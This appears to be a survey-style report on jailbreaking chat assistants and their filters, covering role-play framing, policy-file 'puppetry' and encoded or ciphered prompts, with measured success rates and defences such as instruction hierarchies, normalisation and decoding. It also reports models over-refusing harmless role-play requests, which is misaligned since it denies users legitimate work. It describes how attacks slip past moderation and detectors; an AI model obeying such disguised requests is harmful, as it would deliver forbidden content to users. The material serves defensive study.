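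Let r be that difference without role-play and δ the difference with it. Both are long lists of numbers. The score is

⟨δ, r⟩ ÷ ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖r‖² is the same calculation with r and itself. A score near 1 means that the original distinction is still at about full strength, and a score near 0 means that little of it is left.

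Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score over the words of the request and again at the tokens just before the answer. When role-play had overcome a refusal, the score in the later layers of three models fell from 0.75–0.80 at the request to 0.09–0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was higher, at 0.26–0.30. Adding the lost difference back at that point restored refusal, in some settings for every request, but the researchers tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the edit.

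This fits the "competing objectives" explanation by Wei and colleagues better than the idea that the model fails to recognise the request. It is also encouraging for content filters, since a separate model may be able to detect the harm that the answering model fails to act on. For most of the models, the plain requests came with a standard system message that the role-play versions lacked, which weakens the comparison. But Gemma, which had no system message in either case, showed the same pattern.

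Personas may contribute less to these attacks than their prominence suggests. In prompts without a persona, adding a fictional setting to the closing instructions about the task raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to a prompt that had only the setting raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to prompts that already had both raised it by another 12.4, though there was less room for an increase. A filter that looks mainly for personas could therefore miss much of what makes these attacks work.

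Larger and newer models also have this weakness. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) report in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* that story-based prompts succeeded in 71.3 per cent of attempts on average across 26 models from nine providers.

### DeepInception and ReNeLLM

Suppose the model's story says that the girl put her key in the green door. If the real door is green, the story reveals its colour and breaks the rule, but an output filter receives only what looks like a line from a children's story. To catch it, the filter would need access to the rule and a way to recognise that the fictional door might stand for the real one. Dangerous subjects are simpler in principle, because instructions that work outside the story are harmful whichever character gives them. The filter still has to distinguish such instructions from a story in which a character commits a crime.

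Xin and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise a harmful request. DeepInception hides it in nested fictional scenes. ReNeLLM rewords it and places it in an innocuous task. That task can be code completion instead of a story, so ReNeLLM is only partly a role-play attack. The table shows the results against GPT-4o and, for comparison, the filters' detection rates on the same requests in plain wording.

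| | Plain wording | DeepInception | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 5% | 76% |
| Inputs flagged by OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 73% | 29% |
| Inputs flagged by Llama Guard | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Inputs flagged by o3 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Outputs flagged by OpenAI's moderation service | – | 5% | 57% |
| Outputs flagged by Llama Guard | – | 4% | 93% |
| Outputs flagged by o3 | – | 77% | 97% |

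OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost as many requests disguised in DeepInception's layers of fiction as plain ones. The disguise also had little effect on GPT-4o. But DeepInception succeeded in 62 per cent of cases against Vicuna, an older open model, even though the two filters' detection rates on input were almost the same as for GPT-4o. A filter's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a given model.

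ReNeLLM worked far more often, and the moderation service caught fewer than a third of its inputs. Xin and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to be inconspicuous survive filtering for longer. That is true of the moderation service, but Llama Guard flagged slightly more of ReNeLLM's inputs than of DeepInception's. ReNeLLM's rewording may have removed cues that the moderation service relies on, but the test did not separate the effects of rewording and nesting.

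The choice of filter matters much more for ReNeLLM than for DeepInception. With ReNeLLM, 39 per cent of attempts got past the moderation service at both stages, compared with 3 per cent for Llama Guard. Since 76 per cent of attempts succeeded, at least 15 per cent (76 + 39 − 100) and at most 39 per cent must have both succeeded and got past the moderation service. Out of 417 requests, that is between about 63 and 163 harmful answers reaching the user. With Llama Guard the maximum is about 13. For DeepInception the maximum is about 21 with either filter, because so few attempts succeeded.

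These calculations are less certain than they look, because the results table repeats some of the figures they use for a different attack. The 90 per cent figure for Llama Guard is at least plausible, since it flagged 89 per cent of ReNeLLM's inputs in the tests on Llama 3.1 and 92 per cent in the tests on GPT-4 Turbo.

A strict output filter can misjudge fiction. With DeepInception, o3 flagged 77 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, although the judge counted only 5 per cent of the attempts as successful. At least 72 per cent of the answers therefore triggered the filter without the judge counting them as jailbreaks. The researchers had asked o3 whether the text described harmful behaviour, and a crime story does that even if it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime.

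### Telling a detector which techniques to look for

An operator could try to improve a filter by describing the techniques attackers use. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful attacks on Minerva and asked whether each user was attempting a jailbreak. They then repeated the test with their taxonomy of jailbreak techniques added to GPT-5's instructions. The taxonomy separates role-play proper, in which the model acts as a particular person or an unrestricted AI, from fictional framing and from claims that a request is for something harmless, such as research or a game. Both the taxonomy and the attacks in the test also include techniques unrelated to role-play.

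With the taxonomy, GPT-5's detection rate rose from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent. It caught 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split. It missed another 18 attacks both times. In a separate test, it was still poor at naming the techniques, identifying on average 26 per cent of the broad families present, up from 22 per cent without the taxonomy.

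All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 got better at recognising jailbreaks or just became more likely to treat any conversation as an attack. Giarrusso and colleagues also left out the hidden-word and arbitrary-restriction tasks, because judging the user's intent in them is subjective. An operator with a rule like the one about the door would need to run its own test.

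Zaratiana and colleagues did include harmless prompts when they tested their filter, GLiGuard, and their results suggest that part of such a gain may come from flagging prompts more readily, including harmless ones. GLiGuard can check a prompt for general safety, for categories of harm and for 11 jailbreak strategies, one of which is role-play. They measured it with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the filter misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Adding the strategy check to the other two improved the score slightly on two sets of plainly harmful or adversarial prompts, but lowered it from 69.0 to 66.9 on a set from OpenAI with more borderline cases. The average over five sets fell from 87.7 to 87.3. They attributed the drop to extra false positives and left the strategy check out of the default settings.

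### The cost to fiction and training

Novelists writing villains, security teams rehearsing attacks and call-centre trainees practising on angry customers make requests that have the same form as a role-play jailbreak. Chowdhury and colleagues used four settings in their attacks: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and the study of historical cases. People do legitimate work in all four. When the researchers edited the models' internal states to counteract the effect of the setting, refusals of the matched harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

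A filter can avoid blocking legitimate fiction by judging the role and the request separately. Under a set of moderation rules in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an instruction to stay in character is safe unless it comes with a claim that there are no rules or ethics. A jailbreak persona is safe if the user only asks the model to confirm it, but unsafe once the user asks for an action. Such rules would allow the trainee's angry customer and block Max the decorator. But the story about the girl and her door contains no claim that the rules are gone, so a filter that depended on such claims would miss it.

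Models may already be too restrained for some role-play. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025 play 800 characters, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model scored each performance, starting at five points and deducting for each lapse in the portrayal. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but good characters and egoists. The models were worst at portraying deceit and manipulation, and often substituted open aggression.

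Yi and colleagues plausibly blame safety training, but they did not compare the same models with and without it. *RoleCDE* (2026) similarly found that models facing dilemmas in character usually made the conventionally moral choice, even when the role called for another. These studies used fictional characters, but a trainee practising with a model that plays a manipulative customer would probably meet the same problem. This restraint doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because a model that plays a villain too politely can still reveal forbidden information.

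### Refusing role-play altogether

An assistant with a narrow purpose can avoid much of this conflict by refusing all role-play. A benefits assistant doesn't need to play characters, and the false alarm about the marketer wouldn't matter there because the assistant has no reason to answer that prompt. GOV.UK Chat comes close to this policy. Its router should turn away any request for a story, harmful or not, though GDS has published no figures for role-play.

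A complete ban on role-play is hard to define, however. "Imagine I had two children and worked part-time. What help could I get?" is a hypothetical scene, but also a natural way to ask about benefits. A filter that blocked the word "imagine" would turn away the people the service is meant to help. It would be better to refuse invented characters, dialogue and plots, but accept hypothetical questions that the assistant can answer entirely from its documents. An attacker could add a forbidden request to a question about childcare, so the assistant would still need an output filter.

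The ban also shouldn't be only in the answering model's instructions. Students attacking Minerva had a 48 per cent success rate at breaking arbitrary restrictions of that kind, which Giarrusso and colleagues call unusually high for their tasks. A current model would probably do better than Minerva, but role-play works by outweighing instructions, so it can outweigh a rule against role-play too. The ban is safer in a separate router, although a carefully written prompt may also get past that.

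An assistant built for practicing conversations has to allow role-play, but its operator can choose the persona it plays. In customer-service training, for example, the operator can write the part of the angry customer and have the trainee write only the replies. The trainee then never needs to assign the model a new persona, so a filter can block any message that does. An attack made up of ordinary-looking replies would still get past that check unless the filter read the whole conversation.

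## Policy puppetry: requests written to look like rules

In policy puppetry, an attacker writes a request to look like a configuration or policy file. To get past the door assistant's rule, for example, the attacker might send what looks like a settings file that lists the door's colour as a permitted topic, so that the rule seems to have changed.

### Why the form of a text can lend it authority

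The model reads everything as one sequence of tokens. Special markers called role tags show where each part begins and whether it comes from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user or a tool such as a search. Users normally can't add real tags, but they can imitate the style of any source. If the model relies more on style than on tags, the imitation may work.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured whether a text's style or its label matters more. They put the same pieces of web text inside each of five kinds of tag and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the text never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88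 per cent that the messages were user text, so the style outweighed the label.

Style also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the target model's own reasoning style and added it to harmful requests, and 61 per cent of the attacks succeeded. When another model reworded the same arguments in a neutral style, only 10 per cent succeeded.

These experiments did not include policy files, and one result suggests that policy puppetry may work differently. The probe identified system text mainly by its position. The later a token came, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. A fake policy file usually comes late, in the user's message, so the model may not mistake it for the operator's instructions.

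The policy format may itself make a model more likely to comply. Models learn from many configuration files, in which settings determine what a program does. They also learn from conversations laid out by role, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the replies in these conversations nearly always follow the system's instructions. A model could learn from both to comply with text that looks like a rule. This is plausible, but measuring how much the format contributes would require testing the same request with and without it.

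### What HiddenLayer announced in April 2025

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, introduced policy puppetry on 24 April 2025. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) got a healthcare chatbot to provide a treatment plan, although it had been instructed not to give medical advice. They wrote their request in the form of a policy and tailored it to the chatbot's instructions.

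They also wrote an adaptable prompt for any model and any forbidden subject. It combined the policy form with role-play and, sometimes, altered spelling. One of the researchers told Forbes (*One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards*, 2025) that they had found it while working on GPT-4o and were surprised that it worked on practically all the other models.

The announcement lists 21 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and marks the prompt as effective against all of them. The prompt needed minor changes for three models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview). HiddenLayer blamed a systemic weakness in how developers train models on instructions and policies, and said this weakness would make the problem hard to fix.

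A "Yes" in the list means only that the prompt worked at least once, so a prompt that worked once in 50 attempts would get the same "Yes" as one that never failed. McCauley and colleagues don't say how many times they tried each model, how often they succeeded or how they judged success.

They also didn't test the prompt's elements separately. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a fictional setting can greatly increase harmful compliance, so role-play may account for much of the adaptable prompt's effect. The healthcare example is better evidence that the policy format has an effect, because it had no fictional scene, although it did assign the chatbot a role.

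The announcement also doesn't include results for models behind separate content filters. Microsoft's Copilot, one of the 21 entries, is a complete product that may have had its own filters, but the list doesn't show whether any were active. The prompt's success against the other models is therefore weak evidence that it would work against an assistant with checks on its input and output.

HiddenLayer argued that customers needed external monitoring. In *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), the company said that retraining a model to resist one trick often leaves it open to another, and that removing the relevant material from the training data would be impractical. Both points are reasonable, but HiddenLayer sells such monitoring, and its list of vulnerable models is not evidence that the monitoring works.

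### Later tests of the same prompt

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested HiddenLayer's published template on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a baseline for their own attacks. The template's attack success rate was between 1.4 and 6.3 per cent on four collections of harmful requests, but 28.5 per cent on a fifth, HarmBench. The rate on HarmBench was almost the same for the larger gpt-oss-120b.

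Most of these rates are far lower than one might expect from HiddenLayer's list. But OpenAI released the gpt-oss models after HiddenLayer had published the prompt, and Chen and colleagues reused the template, whereas HiddenLayer had adjusted its wording for the more resistant models. The rates measure how well two models resisted a well-known prompt, and an attacker who kept revising it might do better.

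There seem to be no comparable published figures for the leading closed models of 2026. The original prompt has been public for over 18 months, so it is unlikely to still work reliably on them. But resistance to familiar attacks may not extend to new ones. Ye and colleagues report success rates of at most 4 per cent for standard jailbreaks on the models they attacked, but between 17 and 52 per cent for fake reasoning on the GPT-5 family.

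### Training models to rank instructions by source

The main remedy is to train the model to rank instructions by where they come from, whatever form they take. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above text from tools, including retrieved documents. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's assistant should agree to a request to speak Spanish but ignore an order to sell a car for a dollar.

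To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if no useful answer was possible. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved robustness by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack not used in training, including jailbreaks.

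The jailbreak result is weaker evidence for ranking than it appears. The researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so the model can't have resisted them by ranking the user below the operator. It may have become more likely to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests written in that style more often.

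This training soon showed its limits. In July 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Willison reported the finding in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. HiddenLayer later presented its prompt as the first to defeat nearly all leading models since the hierarchy was introduced.

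Some researchers have tried to build the ranking of instructions into the model's internal processing. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares marking the start of each segment with special tokens to attaching signals to every token. Its experiments rank the operator's and the user's instructions equally, above documents and other data. That could help against instructions hidden in a document, but not against a user who sends a fake policy file.

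Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. They define the correct behaviour as a process of elimination. Let B be the set of answers still allowed, starting with every possible answer, and let C be the set that satisfies the instructions at the next rank down. At each rank, the set is updated as follows:

new B = B ∩ C, if any answers are in both sets; otherwise, new B = B

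Suppose the system message forbids naming the door's colour. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French without naming the colour. If the user sends a policy file that requires naming the colour, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the file, whatever its format.

The hierarchy helps only if a higher-ranked instruction conflicts with the request. HiddenLayer's healthcare chatbot had a rule against medical advice, so the hierarchy applied to that attack. But if the system message doesn't mention a dangerous subject, a request about it conflicts with no instruction, and the model has to rely on its other safety training. Operators can fix this by writing their safety rules into the system message. When Guo and colleagues did so, their trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.6 per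 cent for the original GPT-5 Mini.

The researchers trained the model on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could check whether each answer obeyed the higher-ranked rule. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with that rule and revised them based on which ones failed. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Robustness to fake system messages, probably the closest of these attacks to policy puppetry, also improved.

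The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went.

| Defence | Tasks on which an attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini after the new training | 11.7% | 52 |
| The same trained model with an output filter | 7.1% | 43 |

This is a large improvement, especially as the attackers made more attempts against the trained model. Still, a persistent attacker succeeded on about one task in nine, or one in 14 with the output filter. The training also made the model worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71 to 66 per cent. OpenAI describes the trained version as an internal model, so these figures do not apply directly to a model operators can buy.

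Guo and colleagues measured only the model's behaviour, so their results don't show whether it distinguishes sources better or just recognises more attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly recognise known attacks. If they are right, a sufficiently unfamiliar policy file could still bypass those defences.

Developers who build assistants also have to label each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* warns that models are trained to give more influence to text with a privileged label. A developer who pastes retrieved passages into the system message therefore gives them some of the operator's authority.

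### Why filters can't simply block structured text

An input filter could flag every message that looks like a configuration or policy file. On GOV.UK Chat, this would flag few legitimate messages, because someone asking about childcare rarely needs to send such a file. It would flag more of them on an IT help desk, where people often paste in a settings file and ask why a program won't start. It could also flag an employee who pastes in part of an expenses policy and asks whether it covers a taxi.

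Suppose a help desk receives 10,000 questions a day, of which 500 contain text written to look like rules and five of those are attacks. A filter that blocks all such text stops the five attacks but also blocks 495 ordinary questions, so 99 per cent of its blocks are mistakes.

The assistant's own input causes the same difficulty. Its standing instructions are rules, the passages it retrieves from a staff handbook are policies, and systems such as GOV.UK Chat attach page descriptions and headings to each passage. A filter that checks the whole input would find policy-like text in every request, so it must distinguish the user's text from the rest.

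### Filters that look for the form and filters that look for the request

OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of filters released in October 2025, checks for jailbreak techniques separately from harmful content. Its jailbreak detector uses a language model to look for techniques such as role-play, disguised text and attempts to override policy. The detector is not designed to flag harmful requests in plain wording, and OpenAI recommends a moderation filter for those.

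In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) tried HiddenLayer's earlier technique on the detector with its default settings. The detector blocked the prompt, with 95 per cent confidence that it was a jailbreak. The researchers later got past it with a version that also manipulated the detector's judgement.

The block shows that a separate filter can stop a prompt that had worked on many models. But this was a single demonstration with a prompt that had been public for months. It included no harmless configuration files, so it can't show whether the detector would have let them through.

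The table shows what each kind of filter would be expected to do with four messages.

| User's message | Filter that looks for the form | Filter that looks for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file asking for dangerous instructions | Flags it | Flags it, if it can find the request |
| Policy file asking for the door's colour | Flags it | Passes it, unless it knows the operator's rule |
| Real settings file with a question about an error | Wrongly flags it | Passes it |
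| Plain request for dangerous instructions | Passes it | Flags it |

A filter that looks for rule-like formatting can protect an unusual rule, such as the one about the door, even if it wasn't built with that rule in mind. But attackers can change the formatting, while innocent users will keep sending settings files that the filter may flag. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument about models, that a defence based on suspicious style must also treat legitimate text in that style as suspect.

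A filter that looks for the request itself should cause fewer false alarms on technical questions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a filter for coding assistants that judges the meaning of prompts to prevent leaks of confidential data. On 927 prompts, it caught 96.5 per cent of those it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of the rest. This was not a jailbreak test, but it suggests a filter can work where code and configuration files are routine.

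It would make sense for a help desk to treat the policy form as a reason for a closer check instead of an automatic block. The filter could identify the user's request, ignoring the file's claims about what is allowed, and compare it with the operator's rules. It would pass the question about the program that won't start and block the one about the door. Prompts like HiddenLayer's are harder because role-play and altered spelling can hide the request even if the filter ignores the policy form.

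## Encoding: text the model can read and the filter cannot

Encoding attacks disguise text in a way that the answering model can undo but the filter can't. Altered spelling is the mildest form. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, which they applied to a model's own safety training, also fits filters. A filter learns from labelled examples written almost entirely in ordinary language, while a large model incidentally learns Morse code and simple ciphers from the web.

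### What the filter receives

To write a word in Base64, a computer takes the text three characters at a time and rewrites each group as four characters from an alphabet of 64. The word "hello" becomes:

aGVsbG8=

The equals sign fills out an incomplete group. If the user types a space before the word, the result is IGhlbGxv, which looks quite different. An operator therefore can't block an encoded word by adding one string to a list.

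A filter built on a language model receives text as tokens, not letters. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occur together most often in a large collection of text. A common word such as "hello" usually ends up as a single token, which appears in many of the sentences used to train the filter. An encoded version of the word is rare, so it breaks into several short fragments that the filter has not learned to associate with a greeting.

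Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, show the effect on a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. They disguised it with a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet. Both versions have 613 characters, but GPT-4o's tokeniser turns the original into 128 tokens and the disguised version into 294, so the average token length falls from 4.8 characters to 2.1.

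### Four kinds of transformation

Character substitution leaves the text more or less readable to a person. "Green" might become "gr33n", or contain a letter from another alphabet that looks the same on screen. Standard encodings, such as Base64 and Morse code, use public conventions to represent text in another form. Ciphers replace or rearrange letters according to a rule, which the user may have to explain to the model. Invisible characters take up no space, so a person sees "green" while the filter receives extra characters between the letters. Giarrusso and colleagues also include translation into languages for which models had little training text.

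Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two small open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 19 transformations, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Each disguised prompt named the encoding but did not ask for decoding. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful prompts each filter blocked, with a range for groups with several transformations.

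| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 |
| Character substitution (3 types) | 79–92 | 0–75 |
| Standard encodings and ciphers (12 types) | 0–2 | 0 |
| Invisible characters (2 types) | 0–83 | 0–71 |
| Reversed letters or words (2 types) | 0–65 | 0–73 |

Neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked any prompts in Base64. Results for one filter did not reliably predict results for the other. When the prompts used full-width letters, a wide form of the Latin alphabet made for East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

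These figures don't show how many attacks would have worked, because the researchers did not test an answering model. They did ask the general models underlying the two filters to write out the hidden text. One recovered no text from 12 of the 19 transformations, and the other recovered none from 14. An assistant running on such a small model would often fail to understand the attack too. The danger comes from putting a small filter in front of a much more capable model.

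Some of this danger may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case.

A filter can also recover the meaning of a disguised request and still pass it. More training on verdicts could correct that failure, but it wouldn't help a filter that never recovered the meaning. To distinguish these failures, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect harmful plain prompts from the filter's internal state, then applied it unchanged to disguised ones. With Llama Guard 3, the probe flagged 77 per cent of prompts in one Caesar cipher, while the filter blocked none. But the filter's underlying model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe had probably picked up some superficial feature of the text.

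After stricter controls were applied, clear evidence of the second failure remained only for invisible characters placed between letters. With those characters, each filter passed 7 or 8 of the 100 harmful prompts even though its internal state contained a signal of the harm. For ciphers, the method couldn't show which failure had occurred.

### CodeChameleon against GPT-4o

Among the attacks that Xin and colleagues ran against models with filters, CodeChameleon is the closest to a cipher. The prompt includes the decryption code, so the model doesn't need to know the cipher in advance, but it must be able to follow the code. The attack succeeded in only 12 per cent of cases against Vicuna, the older open model that had been so vulnerable to nested stories. It succeeded in 54 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo and 71 per cent against GPT-4o. We would expect this order from mismatched generalisation,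 although the models differ in safety training as well as ability.

The next table shows how three filters performed when GPT-4o was the answering model. The last column gives the possible range for attempts that succeeded and got past the filter at both stages.

| Filter | Inputs flagged | Outputs flagged | Pass rate | Succeeded and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% | 12–41% |
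| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 0–13% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 0–2% |

For the moderation service, 71 of every 100 attempts worked and 41 went unflagged. By the same reasoning as for ReNeLLM, between 12 (71 + 41 − 100) and 41 of every 100 did both. Across the 417 requests in the test, between about 50 and 171 harmful answers would have reached the user.

The published figures can't narrow this range, because Xin and colleagues give the two totals but not their overlap. They report separate detection rates for successful attacks only when Mistral 7B is the answering model, and GPT-4o's answers may be easier or harder to flag. The true figure is probably nearer 12 per cent than 41. For it to be 41, the service must have flagged the answers to all 29 failed attempts but to only 30 of the 71 successful ones. A failed attempt often ends in a refusal or a garbled answer, which a filter is unlikely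 to flag.

The moderation service flagged 59 per cent of answers and passed the other 41 per cent of attempts at both stages, so its input check caught essentially nothing that the output check missed. Llama Guard's input check added about two percentage points to what its output check caught.

InjecGuard flagged every CodeChameleon prompt, although it missed more than half of the harmful requests in plain wording. It was probably reacting to the code or encrypted text rather than the request. That blocks the attack, but it might also block a programmer's innocent question about a decryption function. The test included no harmless prompts of that kind.

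### Altered spelling in Roblox chat

People also disguise text to get messages to each other past a filter. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (May 2026) examined this on a gaming platform used by many children in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. There, a human recipient rather than a language model had to work out what each message meant.

The researchers recorded the chat on public game servers and used text-recognition software to extract about two million messages. Roblox's filter replaces forbidden words with a row of # signs. To find out how users responded, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked repeatedly. These users altered spellings, replaced letters with digits or symbols, used code words and split phrases over several lines. Some tried one version after another and could see immediately from the # signs which had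 failed.

This shows that people adapt to a working filter, but not how often they succeed. Kaushik and colleagues give no success rate for any technique, and they chose users who had already triggered the filter. Some of the odd spellings may be children's mistakes or text-recognition errors.

They recommend using fixed rules and regularly updated word lists to catch altered spellings, and reserving language models for more serious problems such as grooming. This approach could also suit a chat assistant, at least for simple substitutions. But an assistant that tells users exactly which word it blocked would give them the same kind of feedback as the # signs.

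### Cleaning up the text before the check

Normalising text means converting it to a standard form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated writing whose software replaces look-alike letters using a table, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces. The table is necessary because computers treat the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as unrelated letters, so the usual method of breaking characters into simpler parts doesn't convert one into the other. The paper reports that it was better to train the detector on the original text and normalise text only when the detector was in use, because normalising the training text removed disguised examples from which the detector could learn.

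*Baszta* (2026) presents a Polish safety filter and tests it on prompts disguised in six ways, including look-alike letters, inserted spaces and repeated characters. The disguises changed an average of 8.7 per cent of the filter's decisions about which categories of harm a prompt contained. Normalising the text reduced this to 3.0 per cent, and to zero for look-alike letters. The developers created the disguises themselves, so an attacker who invented a new one might change more decisions. All 520 test prompts were harmful, so the results don't show whether normalising leads to more false positives.

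Normalizing text before filtering it can damage legitimate text. Removing accents turns the Polish word "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). *Baszta*'s software leaves accents alone, and its step for turning digits back into letters skips numbers and web addresses. Converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would garble a question in Russian, and deleting every invisible character would damage Persian, which uses one of them in ordinary spelling.

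An operator can limit the damage by sending the normalised copy only to the filter and the original to the answering model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both versions and raising an alert if normalising removed invisible or control characters. Normalising might also prevent some false alarms, since Llama Guard 3 flagged 23 of the 100 harmless prompts used by Zhang and colleagues in plain form, but 39 when they contained look-alike letters.

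Base64 has to be decoded, and normalising doesn't help. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for a payment system used by AI agents. The scanner caught look-alike letters and invisible characters but missed instructions in Base64 and URL encoding. A user can also encode text more than once, so the system would have to keep decoding until nothing changed and check the result each time.

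Decoding everything would produce a lot of nonsense. The word "door", for example, is valid Base64 but decodes to meaningless data. A decoder therefore needs a rule for which results to keep, such as accepting only those that contain readable words. Product codes and other legitimate strings can still cause false alarms, which is one reason Amazon gives for letting encoded input through.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested decoding while working with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant searches documents before answering. Their system decodes Base64, reverses Caesar ciphers and translates other languages into English before Llama Guard checks the text. On a mixture of ten jailbreak methods, some of which involved no encoding, the added step raised the share of attacks blocked from 57.7 to 76.2 per cent.

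Extra training on jailbreaks helped more, raising the share to 91.7 per cent without any decoding. Adding the decoder raised it only to 92.1 per cent. The training may have taught the filter to recognise the form of the attacks in the test, in which case decoding would matter more against unfamiliar attacks. But a decoder covers only the transformations its developers anticipated. An attack like CodeChameleon includes its own decryption code, and running untrusted code to check a message would create a new security risk.

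### Flagging unreadable input and checking the answer

A system can also detect encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan divide a prompt's character count by its token count and flag the prompt if the result is too low. They tested this on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five disguises. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, the method classified over 99 per cent of the texts correctly. They chose the thresholds using the same prompts, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. The check adds almost no computation, because the system has to divide the text into tokens anyway.

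Other languages are the main difficulty. Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokeniser, from the older GPT-2 model, to identify text in such scripts. This prevents ordinary Chinese from being mistaken for a cipher, but they do not try to detect encoded Chinese or Arabic.

Filters can also mistake legitimate technical text for an attack. An IT help desk receives error logs and security certificates, and certificates often contain long stretches of Base64. Zychlinski and Kainan examine a few tokens at a time to catch a short encoded passage in a normal message, but this could also flag a serial number or an unusual surname. The payments scanner looks for suspicious instructions rather than unreadable text, but in one small test it also flagged six legitimate texts: two in Hebrew, two containing code and two step-by-step tutorials.

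The right response to a flag depends on the service. GOV.UK Chat could ask the user to rephrase the question in ordinary words, which would barely inconvenience someone asking about childcare. The help desk would do better to pass the log to the model and check the answer more carefully.

Filtering the model's answers avoids much of this problem, because the model often replies to an encoded request in plain language. In the CodeChameleon test, Llama Guard flagged 39 per cent of the inputs but 85 per cent of the outputs. An attacker can ask for an encoded answer too, and then the output filter can't read it either. The operator of an assistant that writes software can't block such answers, but a benefits assistant has no good reason to reply in Base64. Its operator can therefore block unreadable answers, which is far less risky for innocent users than blocking unreadable questions.

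An output filter must still be given any unusual rule, such as the one about the door, although a filter that reads the question and answer together may have more information to use. If the filter checks only the answer, the operator must first pay for the model to write it, and the user may have to wait for the check to finish.

### What encoding does to the document search

Encoding a question may also keep the search from finding the right documents. The search compares the question with the collection by wording or meaning, so it may not match aGVsbG8= ("hello" in Base64) to a page about greetings. A search by meaning can always return the nearest passages, however distant, so the answering model could receive passages unrelated to the question. The model might still decode the question and answer it from its training.

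There seem to be no published measurements of how Base64 or ciphers affect document search in these assistants. The nearest evidence is on spelling mistakes, which reduced a retrieval-augmented system's accuracy from 63.4 to 50.6 per cent in one test in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026). Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the keyword search with a search by meaning.

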